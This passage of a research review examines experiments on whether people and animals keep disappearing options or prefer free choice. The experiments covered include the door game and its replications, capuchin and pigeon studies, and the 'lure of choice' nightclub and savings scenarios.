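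Attachment could explain some of the players' behavior in the door game if they grow attached to rooms by visiting them. Shin and Ariely's second experiment offers some support, because players were four times as likely to give up first on a room they knew less about. They argue that someone interested only in information should instead drop the room she already knows well. This argument is weak because people spend more time in rooms they like. A player who had a few good payoffs in the blue room would click there more and leave it later, whether or not she had become attached to it.

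The timing also differs. Carmon and colleagues studied what people feel after giving up an option, and their theory does not predict that people will try to reverse the choice. The door players paid in advance to prevent a loss. Attachment could explain this only if players expected the discomfort and thought avoiding it was worth several cents. Neither set of experiments tested whether they did.

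Two retractions of papers co-authored by Dan Ariely make independent replication of the door experiments more important, though neither concerns the door game. After researchers questioned the data in one paper, *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021) withdrew it from the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. In September 2026, Psychological Science retracted a paper on deadlines and procrastination by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, who also worked on *Option Attachment*, after an analysis found signs of tampering in its data, as Retraction Watch reported in *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). This retraction does not establish who, if anyone, altered the data, according to Ynetnews in *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation*. Wertenbroch requested the retraction.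 Uri, Joe and Leif (2026), who carried out the analysis, write in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that to the best of their knowledge he never had access to the data.

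## Later tests of whether people keep too many options

Three later studies, by researchers who did not work on the original door game, also found that people do more to keep options that can vanish. The studies do not settle whether this is a mistake. They varied the number of options, how much the options differed and what players expected of them. One research team also compared players with a computer model that learns payoffs but does not account for the risk of losing options.

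### Nine doors

The share of clicks needed to keep every door available rises quickly with the number of doors. A player in the original game could keep her three doors by changing rooms every seven clicks. With the same 15-click limit, she would need five changes in every 17 clicks to keep five doors, and nine in every 15 to keep nine. With nine doors, she would spend 60 percent of her clicks on opening doors, which earns nothing.

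Ejova and colleagues expected people with nine doors to give up at least a few of them. They gave 32 people 300 clicks each and paid them according to the points they collected. Half the players had permanent doors, and half had doors that could vanish. In each half, eight people had doors that all gave 3 points a click on average. The other eight had three doors that gave 1 point, three that gave 3 and three that gave 5. Everyone read the same instructions, so players had to find out for themselves whether the doors differed.

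Players with equal doors that could vanish hardly slowed their switching as the game went on. In their last ten clicks they still changed rooms about four times on average, roughly as often as a player must to keep six doors from vanishing. By then a door was worth almost nothing, because so few clicks remained. Ejova and colleagues note that these players switched nearly three times as often as people in the three-door game, and conclude that having more doors made them hardly more willing to let some go. But the number of switches overstates how attached they were, because they tended to finish with 4 to 6 doors, having let between a third and just over half disappear.

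Players whose doors differed in value tended to keep only 1 to 3 of them. They found the better doors, gave up mostly bad ones and earned more per click. The article's graphs also show that they switched less than players with doors of equal value, though one sentence in the text states the opposite.

A player determined to keep every door would have saved the 1-point doors too. Players may have let those doors go because they were worth little, or because saving them meant giving up more points. A player in a 5-point room who clicks on another door and comes straight back gives up about 10 points, compared with 6 when every room gives 3. A sensible player would take both reasons into account, but so would someone with a moderate dislike of losing doors.

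Ejova and colleagues conclude that people have trouble giving up options mainly when the options are hard to tell apart. A player who has tried nine similar doors can't be sure whether they are all equal or whether she was unlucky with the best one. If the doors can vanish, she also has to use clicks to save them instead of comparing them. This explains much of the switching in the middle of the game, but not the four switches at the end.

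Averages over eight people can also mislead. When the doors were permanent and equal, six players searched briefly and then made most of their clicks on one door, while two kept exploring for most of the game. If chance had put a few more people like those two in the group with vanishing doors, that group would have switched more for reasons unrelated to the threat of losing doors.

### Casinos with different reputations

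Whether an alternative is worth keeping depends partly on how the current option changes with use. A bird that feeds from one bush will soon empty it and need another. A violinist improves with practice and may gain little from keeping up four other instruments. In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) call environments exhaustive when payoffs fall with use and progressive when they rise. They judge behaviour by its ecological rationality, or how well it fits the environment in which someone pursues her goals. By this standard, keeping options open can be sensible for the bird and wasteful for the violinist.

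Sixty-three students in Göttingen played in three computer casinos, each with three rooms and a slot machine in every room. Students had 100 tokens per casino, and one token visibly rolled off the stack whenever they played a machine or changed rooms, which made it hard to miss that switching used up a turn. For some students, a room closed for good after 15 clicks without a visit, while for the rest all rooms stayed open.

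The casinos differed only in what students were told about them. According to the instructions, payoffs rose slightly during a visit to a machine in one casino, fell in another and stayed level in the third. In fact, the three machines paid 50, 55 and 60 points on average, and using them did not change the payoffs in any casino. Any difference in students' behaviour between casinos therefore came from what they expected.

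In the casino with level payoffs, students switched 5.5 times on average when rooms stayed open and 8.9 times when rooms could close. The threat of closure increased switching most where students expected payoffs to fall, as Neth and colleagues had predicted. But it also increased switching where students expected payoffs to rise, even though a student who has found a good machine there has little reason to want another.

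The instructions can be used to check how sensible the switching was. Students were told that a machine returned to its starting level whenever they changed rooms. A student who believed this and expected payoffs to fall needed only one other room, because she could alternate between the two. Saving the third room made sense only while she was still looking for the best machine. Counting the rooms still open at the end would show whether students kept only two.

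The timing of the switches supports the view that students were mostly learning. In the casinos with level and rising payoffs, they had almost stopped switching by the second or third quarter of the game, whether or not rooms could close. When rooms could close, students switched more at first and then cut back more steeply, which fits a longer search at the start. But part of that decline was automatic, because they could not return to rooms that had closed.

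All this searching was expensive. A student who stayed in the first room she entered would have had 99 plays at an average of 55 points, or 5,445 points:

99 × 55 = 5,445

The average student under threat in the casino with level payoffs made 8.9 switches, which left her 90.1 plays. Even if she had made every one of them in the best room, she would have earned slightly less:

90.1 × 60 = 5,406

The average student under threat would have done better by never exploring. She could not have known this in advance, because the instructions did not say how little the machines differed. If the best machine had given 80 points, the same amount of exploring would probably have gained her more points than it lost. Students also received course credit or a flat 8 euros an hour, so losing points cost them no money.

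Neth and colleagues offer several defences of the extra switching when students expected payoffs to rise. Students may not have trusted the casino's reputation, or may have noticed that payoffs weren't rising. Outside the laboratory, people also rarely have a guarantee that their one remaining option will never get worse, so a general habit of keeping some alternatives could serve them well. This last defence is plausible but hard to test, because it could justify keeping an option in almost any experiment. It also gives no way to tell how much switching is too much.

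The experiment shows that people take the need for alternatives into account when they decide how hard to work for them. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed aversion to losing options, but compatible with an aversion that adds a few switches to an otherwise sensible response. Neth and colleagues also mention a simpler mechanism from research on learning, in which restricting access to something can make it more rewarding. In that case, a player could click on a closing room without any thought of using it later.

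### A model that learns but does not plan

An experimenter who wants to know whether people keep more options than ordinary learning requires must estimate how many a learner would keep if the threat of loss had no effect. Navarro, Tran and Baz (2018) used a computer model to make this estimate in *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task*. In their two experiments, players chose repeatedly among several options, which were permanent for some players and could vanish for others. The experiments included fixed payoffs and payoffs that drifted over time (the "restless" in the title).

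For each option, the model stores an estimate m of what the option currently pays and a variance v, which is larger when the estimate is less certain. If payoffs can drift, the model adds a little to every v before each choice, because its earlier estimates may be out of date.

The model chooses by Thompson sampling. It draws one random number for each option from a bell curve with that option's mean m and variance v, then picks the option with the highest draw. It usually picks the option with the highest estimate, but a more uncertain option has a wider curve, so it sometimes produces the highest draw even though its estimate is lower.

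The model then receives a reward r and updates its beliefs about the chosen option with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements:

k = v / (v + n)

new m = m + k × (r − m)

new v = (1 − k) × v

Here n is the variance of single payoffs around the option's current average. The term r − m is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The fraction k determines how far the model moves its estimate towards the new reward.

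Suppose the model's estimate for an option is 50, v and n are both 100, and the option pays 70. Then k is ½, so the estimate rises to 60 and v falls to 50. If v had been only 25, k would have been 0.2 and the estimate would have risen to 54. An unexpected payoff changes the estimate more when the estimate was less certain beforehand.

The same arithmetic makes the model return now and then to options it has neglected, but it does this whether or not those options can vanish. Suppose the favourite has an estimate of 60 and a variance of 50, and another option has an estimate of 50 and a variance of 10. The other option then produces the higher draw about 10 percent of the time, or about 24 percent if its variance has grown to 150 after long neglect.

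The model closely matched people's choices when options were permanent, but people systematically departed from it when options could vanish. They were drawn more strongly to an option as its expiry approached.

This departure from the model is more informative because the model closely matched people's choices when options were permanent. People recheck neglected options in ordinary learning too, but the model already includes that behaviour, so the threat of losing options must have changed how people chose.

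Navarro and colleagues do not conclude that people kept too many options, because they do not treat the model as a standard of rationality. The model chooses using current estimates of the rewards and does not plan ahead. Suppose one option yields 45 now, the favourite yields 50, and both may drift over the next 40 choices. The weaker option could overtake the favourite, so a good planner might give up some reward to keep it. The model does not account for that possibility and may let the option expire.

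A better standard would be the strategy that earns the most on average, but this is very hard to find. Even with six options that never vanished, a player could make 50 choices in about 8 × 10³⁸ sequences, and she would also have to account for every reward each choice might bring. Clever methods avoid checking every sequence, but people are unlikely to do such calculations while they play.

### Keeping options when planning is hard

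Navarro and colleagues suggest that people may keep options to guard against their own limited planning. Someone who can think only a few choices ahead knows that she may overlook a later use for an option. If she keeps it by mistake, she loses a little now and can reconsider soon, but she can't undo dropping it.

Suppose a player is about to drop an option that looks useless, but she suspects that one time in ten such an option would have earned her 10 points more on each of her last 20 choices. Dropping it then costs her 20 points on average:

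1/10 × 20 × 10 = 20

She should be willing to pay up to 20 points to avoid this, even though she can't say what she might have overlooked. But each visit only postpones the expiry. If she needs three visits at 8 points each to keep the option until she can use it, she would pay 24 points, which is more than avoiding the loss is worth.

This hedge differs from ordinary caution about the future because the player keeps options open when she doubts her own plan. She could know exactly how payoffs drift and how long each option lasts, and still have trouble working out what to do, so more information about the payoffs might not stop her from keeping options open.

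The stronger pull near expiry fits this explanation. A player who wants to keep an option with as few visits as possible should wait until it is about to vanish. With a limit of 15 clicks, someone who returns after seven clicks needs about twice as many visits as someone who returns after 14. But a player who dislikes losing options would also feel the threat most strongly just before the loss, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

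The end of the game is a better test, because with ten clicks left there is little to plan and a hedge against bad planning has almost no value. The players with nine equal doors still switched about four times in those ten clicks. Shin and Ariely's players faced an even simpler problem when they knew that all the rooms had the same average payoff, and they also switched more when doors could vanish. Neither result fits the idea that people switch as a hedge and adjust it to the situation. People may instead follow a rule of thumb, such as returning to anything that is about to disappear, without checking whether it still makes sense. Such a rule could be useful over a lifetime even if it wastes clicks at the end of this game.

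An experimenter could test the hedging explanation more directly by having a computer show players how much each option was likely to add over the rest of the game. Players who kept options because they doubted their own plans should then let more of them go, while players who simply dislike seeing options disappear should change much less.

### Monkeys and disappearing icons

Unlike human players, monkeys read no instructions that could make saving options seem part of the task. Perdue and Brown (2018), in *Irrational Choice Behavior in Human and Non-Human Primates*, gave monkeys a choice between two icons that differed in risk but rewarded them at the same overall rate. For example, one icon could bring either one or four food pellets and the other either two or three. According to Englund and Cronin, each time a monkey chose one icon, the other shrank, and it eventually disappeared unless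 the monkey chose it, which restored it to full size.

Capuchin monkeys periodically chose the icon they liked less, which kept it from disappearing. Englund and Cronin see this as evidence that access to choices has intrinsic value beyond the value of the options.

To keep an icon available, the monkeys gave up only their preferred level of risk. The choice that saved the icon also brought food, at the same average rate as the other icon, so the result doesn't show that they wasted anything. In the door game, by contrast, the click that saves a door earns nothing.

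A capuchin might also have a practical reason to keep the less-preferred icon, which would become useful if the monkey's appetite for risk changed, for instance when it got hungrier. Or the shrinking itself may have drawn the monkey's attention. As a control, researchers could let the less-preferred icon shrink without ever vanishing and see whether monkeys still returned to it.

In some environments, animals get more food by going first for whatever is about to disappear. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites and dead tissue off larger fish. Some of these larger fish are residents that will wait, while others are visitors that leave if the cleaner doesn't serve them quickly. A cleaner that serves the visitor first can feed from both.

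Babb, Prétôt and colleagues tested capuchins on a computer version of this problem in *Capuchin monkeys' ability to choose beneficial options is inhibited by added complexity* (2024). Each trial offered two icons worth one pellet each, one permanent and one short-lived. A monkey that took the short-lived icon first could then take the permanent one and get two pellets, but if it took the permanent icon first, the short-lived one vanished and it got only one pellet. Capuchins in earlier experiments with only these two icons had learned to take the short-lived one first.

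Babb and colleagues then mixed in trials with two permanent icons, which always brought two pellets, and trials with two short-lived icons, which always brought one. The monkeys became less likely to take the short-lived icon first in the original kind of trial. Half of the monkeys had previously trained on the simpler task, but this did not help.

The payoffs may explain why the mixture was confusing. In each session, 20 trials offered one icon of each type, ten offered two permanent icons and ten offered two short-lived ones. If a monkey started by choosing at random, then whichever type it chose first, it would get two pellets in about ten trials and one pellet in about ten others, for an average of 1.5. A monkey that only kept track of how much food followed each icon would therefore have no reason at first to prefer the short-lived one. It would have to learn that an icon's value depends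 on what appears beside it.

If the monkeys had been strongly attracted to anything that can disappear, they would have chosen the short-lived icon every time they saw one of each, and would not have needed this learning. They evidently had no such attraction, or it was too weak to make up for the confusing payoffs. But in this task the short-lived icon vanished as soon as the monkey chose the other one. Perdue and Brown's icons shrank in stages, so their capuchins could see an option disappearing and still had time to save it.

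## Animals that prefer free choice to forced choice

The capuchins that went back for a shrinking icon may simply have disliked seeing it disappear. In other experiments nothing disappears, and the animal only decides whether to have a choice. Voss and Homzie (1970) gave rats two paths through a maze to the same outcome, one direct and one with a choice of routes. Perdue and colleagues report that the rats tended to take the path with the choice. Voss and Homzie concluded that choice has intrinsic value, but Munuera and colleagues consider this open to debate. A branching path also gives a rat more to explore and lets it vary its route, and either could attract a rat that has no interest in choosing.

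Catania used lit discs instead of a maze, so he could control what the animal saw and how long it waited for food. Pigeons could first peck at two white discs. One led to a pair of lit discs, and pecking either of them produced food after the same fixed wait. The other led to a single lit disc with that same wait. The pigeons pecked more at the white disc that led to the pair, regardless of how many pecks they made for each food delivery.

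Pigeons' preference for free choice is weak. According to *Free-Choice Preference When One Alternative Is Rarely or Never Chosen*, the share of pecks on the left white disc typically changes by 10 percentage points or less when the free choice switches sides. A pigeon with no favourite side would therefore give the free choice at most about 55 percent of its pecks.

### Hens and a preference that may feed itself

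Goldsmith (2013) repeated Catania's experiment with six hens in *Choosing to Choose*, a master's thesis at the University of Waikato. Each white disc had its own timer, which started the second stage after an average of 30 seconds. The hen then worked for 20 seconds, on one disc or on either of two, to get three seconds of access to wheat. Like the pigeons, the hens preferred two discs.

Separate timers can exaggerate a slight preference for free choice, or for anything else on the same side. A hen that spends most of her time at the left disc will enter the left second stage more often than the right one. She then eats more often after pecking left, which gives her another reason to peck left.

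Goldsmith therefore linked the timers in a second experiment, so that the hens would enter both second stages about equally often. In a third experiment, she kept the timers linked and cut the average wait in the first stage to 10 seconds, which she expected to strengthen the preference. Neither experiment produced as strong a preference as the first experiment had. The unlinked timers may have contributed to that stronger preference, but six hens are too few to estimate by how much.

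Catania, de Souza and Ono had already reduced this problem with pigeons in 2005. They kept each timer running while an entry was waiting, so several entries could accumulate on a side the pigeon had neglected. The pigeons still preferred free choice, which suggests that the timers don't explain the whole effect.

### Lights, colours and the size of the discs

Pigeons might also prefer two lit discs to one because they like lights. Catania tried to check this by leaving both discs lit but cutting off the food from one of them, which gave the pigeon a forced choice with two lights. But when only one of two discs gives food, their colours can show the pigeon which one it is, and his pigeons liked having that information. When offered two displays that each had one disc that gave food and one that did not, they preferred the display in which the two discs had different colours. When every disc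 gave food, different colours made no difference, so the pigeons wanted the information rather than the variety. His check had therefore changed both the number of lights and the information.

Catania and Sagvolden kept number, variety and information equal between free and forced choice by using displays of three discs in one colour and one in the other. They tested four pigeons, according to Goldsmith, and the birds still consistently preferred free choice. In some conditions the odd disc moved around at random, and in others it stayed in a place where the pigeons had previously pecked either a lot or a little. The pigeons preferred free choice in both arrangements.

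The wait for food increased from 10 to 20 to 30 seconds over the first experiment, and in two of the four pigeons the preference for free choice increased with it. One possible explanation is that seeing a free choice gives a pigeon a small, fixed benefit, which should count for more when the wait is longer. But the longer waits also came later in training, and the other two pigeons showed no such increase.

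A pair of discs also gives a pigeon more surface to peck. A preliminary study by Catania and Reich, in *Key area versus number of keys in the pigeon's preference*, found that pigeons preferred two discs even when the total area was equal. Cerutti and Catania (1997), in *Pigeons' preference for free choice*, then compared three sizes of disc more systematically, with less tidy results:

| Comparison | What pigeons usually preferred |
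|---|---|
| One small disc or one medium disc | The medium disc |
| One medium disc or one large disc | Neither |
| Two small discs or one medium disc | The medium disc |
| Two medium discs or one large disc | The two medium discs |

The last comparison is the clearest evidence that area doesn't fully explain the preference for free choice. Pigeons prefer the pair even though the total area is equal and they don't care whether a single disc is medium or large. But the third comparison shows that they value choice only a little, since they would usually give up a second disc to avoid pecking at small ones.

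### An option the pigeons hardly ever used

In all these experiments the pigeons could use both discs of a free choice, and they may have preferred it because they liked moving between them. Catania, de Souza and Ono made the second disc almost useless. In both second stages, a green disc in the middle gave food after 20 seconds. The free choice also had a yellow disc beside it that gave food after 40 seconds, while the forced choice had a red disc that never gave food. The second stage ended with the first delivery of food, so a pigeon that pecked green finished the stage before yellow could give any.

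Five pigeons first learned what each colour meant on its own. When they later saw the colours in pairs, they pecked green almost exclusively and got all their food from it. One bird never pecked yellow or red during the comparison. All five still shifted their first-stage pecks towards the display with yellow, though the shift was small in two birds and did not last in a third.

To test whether the pigeons had been avoiding red, the experimenters removed yellow and gave four of the birds a choice between green alone and green with red. The three whose behaviour stayed steady enough to interpret showed no sign of avoiding red. When the experimenters restored yellow, these three again shifted towards the free choice.

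The birds' preferences could shift 12 times during the experiment, and they moved in the expected direction 10 times. A fair coin tossed 12 times lands heads at least 10 times in about 2 percent of cases, but these shifts were not independent like coin tosses because they came from only five birds. The experimenters also excluded two pilot birds, one because of equipment faults and the other because it had an extreme preference for the left disc. Both eventually preferred free choice too, so excluding them did not create the result.

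Yellow had led to food before and red never had, so perhaps pigeons just like to see colours that go with food. Catania and his colleagues reply that adding more discs that lead to food should then make a display more attractive, but it does not reliably do so. This is a reasonable answer, though a second colour that goes with food could matter more to a pigeon than a third.

### Novelty and favourite places

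Recent experience can also change whether a pigeon prefers free or forced choice. In *Effects of Experience on Preference Between Forced and Free Choice*, Ono (2004) first gave pigeons a period in which both white discs led to a single disc (forced choice), or both led to a pair (free choice). When he then offered one of each, the pigeons quickly shifted towards the one they had not had recently, even when that was the forced choice.

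This does not overturn the earlier results, because pigeons that repeatedly encounter both situations in the same sessions have no reason to find one newer than the other. It does show that the preference for free choice is weak enough for novelty to outweigh it. Pigeons trained on single discs and then offered a pair for the first time may show a strong preference that soon fades.

The most recent challenge, *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* (2026), describes an experiment on whether pigeons seem to like choice because they like pecking in a particular spot. Suppose a pigeon prefers the left side. A free choice with discs on both sides always includes a disc on the left, but a forced choice includes one only some of the time. The pigeon would then seek out the free choice even if it had no interest in choosing.

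This could well explain part of the preference when the single disc moves around. It is a weaker explanation for the experiment with the yellow disc, where green was always in the middle and the pigeons pecked almost nothing else, so they pecked in the same place for the same food whichever display they got. Catania and Sagvolden's test with fixed positions is weaker evidence against the explanation, because a pigeon may not prefer the place where it has pecked fastest. Repeating the green-and-yellow experiment with more birds would do more to settle the question than varying the display again.

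### Monkeys that set the order of their own tasks

Suzuki (1999) used a similar two-stage procedure with long-tailed macaques, varying how likely each alternative was to bring a reward. According to Perdue and colleagues' summary, the monkeys sought the free choice more often as it contained more of the better alternatives. The pigeons' preference, by contrast, did not reliably grow with the number of discs. But a monkey that sometimes picks carelessly gets more food when the free choice contains more good alternatives, so the macaques may have been seeking more food rather than choice itself.

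Perdue and colleagues tried to make the outcomes identical. Their six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys used a joystick to work through four computer tasks: catching a moving circle with the cursor, learning which of two pictures earned a reward, matching a picture to a sample immediately, and matching a picture to a sample after a delay. Each task had four trials worth one pellet each, so a monkey could earn up to 16 pellets per round, whatever the order of the tasks. The tasks were easy, and the monkeys seldom made mistakes.

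Before each round, the monkey picked either the choice icon, which brought up a menu of the four tasks, or the icon that let the computer set their order. In the first experiment, the computer repeated the order the monkey had most recently chosen (a yoked order). The experimenters used ten different pairs of icons, each for 50 rounds. In 20 of the 50, only one icon was available, so that every monkey would learn what both did.

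No monkey reliably preferred to choose. Capuchins picked the choice icon 53.5 percent of the time on average, and rhesus monkeys 51.9 percent. Five of the monkeys then did about 500 rounds with a single pair of icons, and again none had a clear preference. Perdue and colleagues suspected that the monkeys saw no difference between the icons and treated both as start buttons.

The researchers therefore made the difference easier to notice by having the computer put the tasks in random order. With 50 rounds per pair of icons, the monkeys still had no reliable preference. With 500 rounds per pair, a preference appeared and grew. By the third pair, all 11 monkeys preferred to choose the order themselves. They did so between 67 percent of the time, for a capuchin called Nkima, and 99 percent, for a rhesus monkey called Han, who had picked the random order 61 percent of the time with the first pair.

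The experimenters then went back to the yoked order, this time with up to three pairs of icons and about 500 rounds for each. The table gives the average percentage of rounds in which the monkeys picked the choice icon:

| Monkeys | Computer's order | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus | Random | 52.8 | 61.3 | 80.0 |
| Capuchins | Random | 64.7 | 63.8 | 79.6 |
| Rhesus | Yoked | 50.2 | 52.1 | 58.2 |
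| Capuchins | Yoked | 44.5 | 53.1 | 47.8 |

The comparison with random orders can't show that monkeys value choosing itself, because choosing also lets them get food sooner. A monkey that does the quick tasks first has most of its pellets early, while a random order may start with the slowest task. Perdue and colleagues recognise this problem, but reply that with the third pair of icons the preference appeared within the first 40 test rounds, before the monkeys could have learned much about when the food came. But the monkeys had already done about 1,000 rounds with the earlier pairs. They could have learned that one icon in each pair always leads to a menu and that the menu leads to early food, and a monkey that knows this needs only a few rounds to find the right icon in a new pair.

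The yoked order is the stricter test because the pellets come at the same points in the round whichever icon the monkey picks. Day-to-day changes in preference matter less here than in other yoked controls, because each monkey's preferred order hardly changed.

### How strong the yoked result is

With the third pair of icons, four of the five rhesus monkeys significantly preferred to choose, and the species' average preference rose from pair to pair. Two capuchins significantly preferred to choose with the second pair only. Nine of the 31 results, one for each monkey with each pair of icons, favoured choice.

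By the standard Perdue and colleagues used for the choice icon, five of their 31 results show a preference for the yoked icon, which gave the monkeys the computer's order. They write that no monkey had this preference, but they tested only whether each monkey picked the choice icon more often than chance, so they counted even a strong preference for the yoked icon as no preference. With the first pair of icons, a capuchin named Logan picked the choice icon in 23 percent of rounds, and Nala, another capuchin, in 37 percent. Chance would almost never produce percentages that low. Two of the five results came from Nala, who preferred the yoked icon with the first and third pairs and the choice icon with the second.

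Such reversals suggest that some monkeys had a favourite picture. A monkey that likes one picture may pick it hundreds of times without caring what it leads to, and its preference will look highly significant in a test that treats every pick as independent. This could also explain some of the results in favour of choice. It is a poor explanation for the third pair in the random condition, where all 11 monkeys had the same preference, unless they all saw the same pictures and liked the same ones.

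In the yoked comparison, the monkeys also saw different displays, because the choice icon brought up four task icons and the other icon brought up one at a time. Catania and Sagvolden had removed this confound of number and variety for pigeons, but it remains here, although Perdue and colleagues say that they isolated choosing from everything else. To remove it, the computer could show all four task icons in the no-choice condition and let only one of them work.

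Choosing may also have improved the monkeys' performance, an effect that yoking can't control for. Washburn and colleagues had earlier found that rhesus monkeys performed better on tasks they had picked themselves. In three of Perdue's four tasks, a monkey that answered wrongly lost a pellet and had to wait ten seconds, so even a small improvement would have benefited it. But the monkeys made few errors anyway, so they had little room to improve.

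The rhesus monkeys may also have carried a habit over from the random condition, where choosing had brought more reward. *Effects of a History of Differential Reinforcement on Preference for Choice* (Karsina, Thompson and Rodriguez, 2011) reports a similar effect in people. For a period, participants earned more by picking free choice, and then the rewards were made equal again. The participants went on preferring free choice, and in five of them the change was large and lasting. But a habit should have been strongest at the start of the yoked condition and then faded, whereas the rate at which the monkeys picked free choice started at 50 percent and rose to 58.

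Rhesus monkeys may value choosing a little even when it brings them nothing else, but the capuchins showed no consistent sign of this. Perdue and colleagues point out that their monkeys already had a good deal of control, because they could stop working whenever they liked and got their normal food each day whether or not they worked. Animals with less freedom might care more about such a small choice.

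### Whether any animal has paid

None of these experiments shows an animal giving up food in order to choose. The pigeons and hens got the same grain after the same wait on either side, and Perdue's monkeys did the same tasks for the same pellets. Taking the maze path with the choice would have taken the rats extra effort if that path had been longer, but preferring it doesn't by itself show that they made any. When a pigeon could have either a choice or something else it wanted, such as a disc of comfortable size, it usually took the other thing. Pigeons can even prefer a forced choice when the free one includes a temptation.

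Catania, de Souza and Ono come closest to a price. They describe a typical preference as 52.5 percent of pecks for the free choice and 47.5 percent for the forced one, and note that pigeons divide their pecks in about the same way when one disc brings 52.5 food deliveries an hour and the other 47.5. Pigeons tend to match their pecks to the food in this manner, which allows a rough calculation. Suppose both sides actually bring 50 deliveries an hour, and let x be the number that the free-choice side seems to be worth:

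x / (x + 50) = 0.525, so x ≈ 55

A free choice would then be worth about 10 percent more food to a pigeon. This would be easy to test by reducing the food on the free-choice side step by step until the pigeon pecks equally on both sides. If the calculation is right, pigeons should still prefer the free choice with 5 percent less grain and abandon it with 15 percent less. They might instead abandon it at the first reduction if they use choice only to break ties.

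An experimenter could also make animals work for the free choice by requiring more pecks to reach it. The results would be harder to interpret, because animals don't always avoid extra work. They sometimes work for food even when identical food is freely available beside them.

How much animals will give up for a choice matters to the people who keep them. Perdue and colleagues recommend giving captive primates more choice and control whenever possible, which is easy to accept if it doesn't mean giving up something else. A zoo that must decide between a more varied enclosure and better food needs to know how much the animals care about each. In *Freedom and Animal Welfare* (2021), Browning and Veit argue that only measurement can settle whether freedom matters to animals for its own sake or for what it provides. For example, a wild animal's large territory may just be the area it needs to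 find enough food, water and shelter. Yet some wide-ranging carnivores develop repetitive behaviours in zoos that meet their other needs, which suggests that space itself matters to them.

### A second food source as insurance

Catania and Sagvolden suggested that evolution favoured animals that lean towards free choice, which could explain why a pigeon would prefer a display because of a disc it never pecks. If they are right, one reason may be that a second option is useful when the first fails. A bird that has chosen a place with two bushes can still feed from one if competitors strip the other or a predator settles beside it.

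Suppose each bush fails one day in ten, independently of the other. A bird with one bush goes hungry on 10 percent of days, and a bird with two goes hungry on 1 percent:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

A third bush reduces this to 0.1 percent, which matters little by comparison. Insurance therefore gives a bird good reason to want a second source of food but very little reason to want a fourth. This fits the finding that pigeons' preference does not reliably grow with more discs. Catania and his colleagues saw that finding as a difficulty for the idea that pigeons learn to like free choice because it has served them well. But it is only a weak objection to either the learning or the insurance account, because the learned benefit of each additional option can shrink in the same way.

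Insurance also explains why the yellow disc could matter without ever producing food, since a spare source is useful as long as it would work if the first one failed. It may also explain why pigeons preferred two medium discs to one large one, because in the wild a single large bush can be lost all at once. In the laboratory, though, a second disc provides almost no insurance, because both discs operate the same feeder and neither brings food if it jams. For insurance to explain the preference, the pigeon would have to be responding to how useful a second source has usually been, either to its ancestors or in its own life.

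An experimenter could separate those two histories by raising birds on a single source of food that never failed, so that they never gained anything from having an alternative. If these birds still preferred two discs to one on their first tests, the preference would probably be inherited. This would hold only if single discs were as new to them as pairs, because Ono's pigeons were drawn to whatever they had not met recently. The birds in the 2005 experiment were new to the laboratory and had learned only to peck a white disc, but they may have had earlier experience with food elsewhere.

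Making the discs fail would also help. In one condition, the green disc would sometimes stop working while the yellow one still worked. In another, both would fail together. Birds that can learn the value of a backup should come to prefer the pair more strongly in the first condition. If they preferred the pair equally in both, it would look more like a fixed preference, which evolution could have produced but which no longer adjusts to whether the second disc is useful.

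Even if animals value free choice as insurance against a food source failing, it is unclear how hunger should affect their preference for it. A bird close to starving has the most to lose if its only food source fails, so it might want the insurance more. But Catania, de Souza and Ono suggest that free choice may count for relatively more when an animal is full, because food then counts for less. A hungry pigeon might therefore peck less for free choice, even if it wants the insurance more, because it also wants the next meal more.

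Comparisons between species avoid this problem. If the preference for free choice evolved as insurance against losing a food source, birds whose food often disappears without warning should show it more strongly than related birds with a steady supply. The difference would be evidence of inheritance only if it remained when both kinds of bird grew up on the same reliable feeder.

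## People who choose to choose when it cannot improve the outcome

People, unlike pigeons, can read a description of every option before deciding whether to have a choice. Bown, Read and Summers used this in *The lure of choice* (working paper 2002, journal version 2003) to test whether people are more likely to choose an option simply because another is offered alongside it.

### A nightclub that nobody wants

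Participants imagined a night out in a small town with three nightclubs. Club Cherish cost £4 and didn't play very good music. Club Diesel cost £12 and played enjoyable music. Club Atom played music as enjoyable as Diesel's but cost £15. When 48 people chose directly among the three, they split almost evenly between Cherish and Diesel, and nobody chose Atom.

In the experiment itself, participants first decided which part of town to send their taxi to. One part had two clubs and the other had one. For half of the participants, Atom was in the same area as Diesel, and for the other half it was near Cherish. Bown (2006) gives the results for 150 people in her doctoral thesis, which is also called *The lure of choice*:

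| Area with two clubs | Chose Cherish | Chose Diesel | Chose Atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel and Atom | 36% | 60% | 4% |
| Cherish and Atom | 45% | 36% | 19% |

Participants knew the prices and the music from the start, so anyone who wanted Diesel should have gone there wherever Atom was. But Diesel's share fell from 60 to 36 percent when Atom was on the other side of town. About 14 people ended up at Atom, where they would have paid £15 for music that Diesel offered for £12. The night out was imaginary, so they didn't lose any real money.

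Marketing researchers know that a product can look better next to an inferior version of itself. Bown describes a study by Szrek and Baron in which people would pay more for an insurance policy when it was offered with an inferior alternative than when it was offered alone. The comparison may have made the policy look like a bargain. But if Atom's only effect was to make Diesel look better, it should have done so whichever side of town Atom was on.

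Bown acknowledges that people have a practical reason to prefer an area with two clubs, because if one is closed or dull, the other is close by. She therefore also asked 100 people to imagine investing £5,000 in one of three savings accounts at two banks. One account paid 6.1 percent interest but required 60 days' notice for withdrawals, and another paid 5 percent with instant access. The lure was a compromise, paying 6 percent with 45 days' notice. The 6.1 percent account attracted 68 percent of people when its bank also offered the lure and 42 percent when it didn't. For the instant-access account, the figures were 38 and 22 percent.

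In a casino version, participants imagined having a single token left, so they could not change their minds. They could play for a 45 percent chance of £50 or a 37.5 percent chance of £60, both worth £22.50 on average. One of these gambles shared a table with a lure, a less valuable option worth about £18.75. According to *Reply to PCIRR decision letter reviews #595*, which summarises the experiments for a planned replication, people still chose each gamble more often when it was the one beside the lure.

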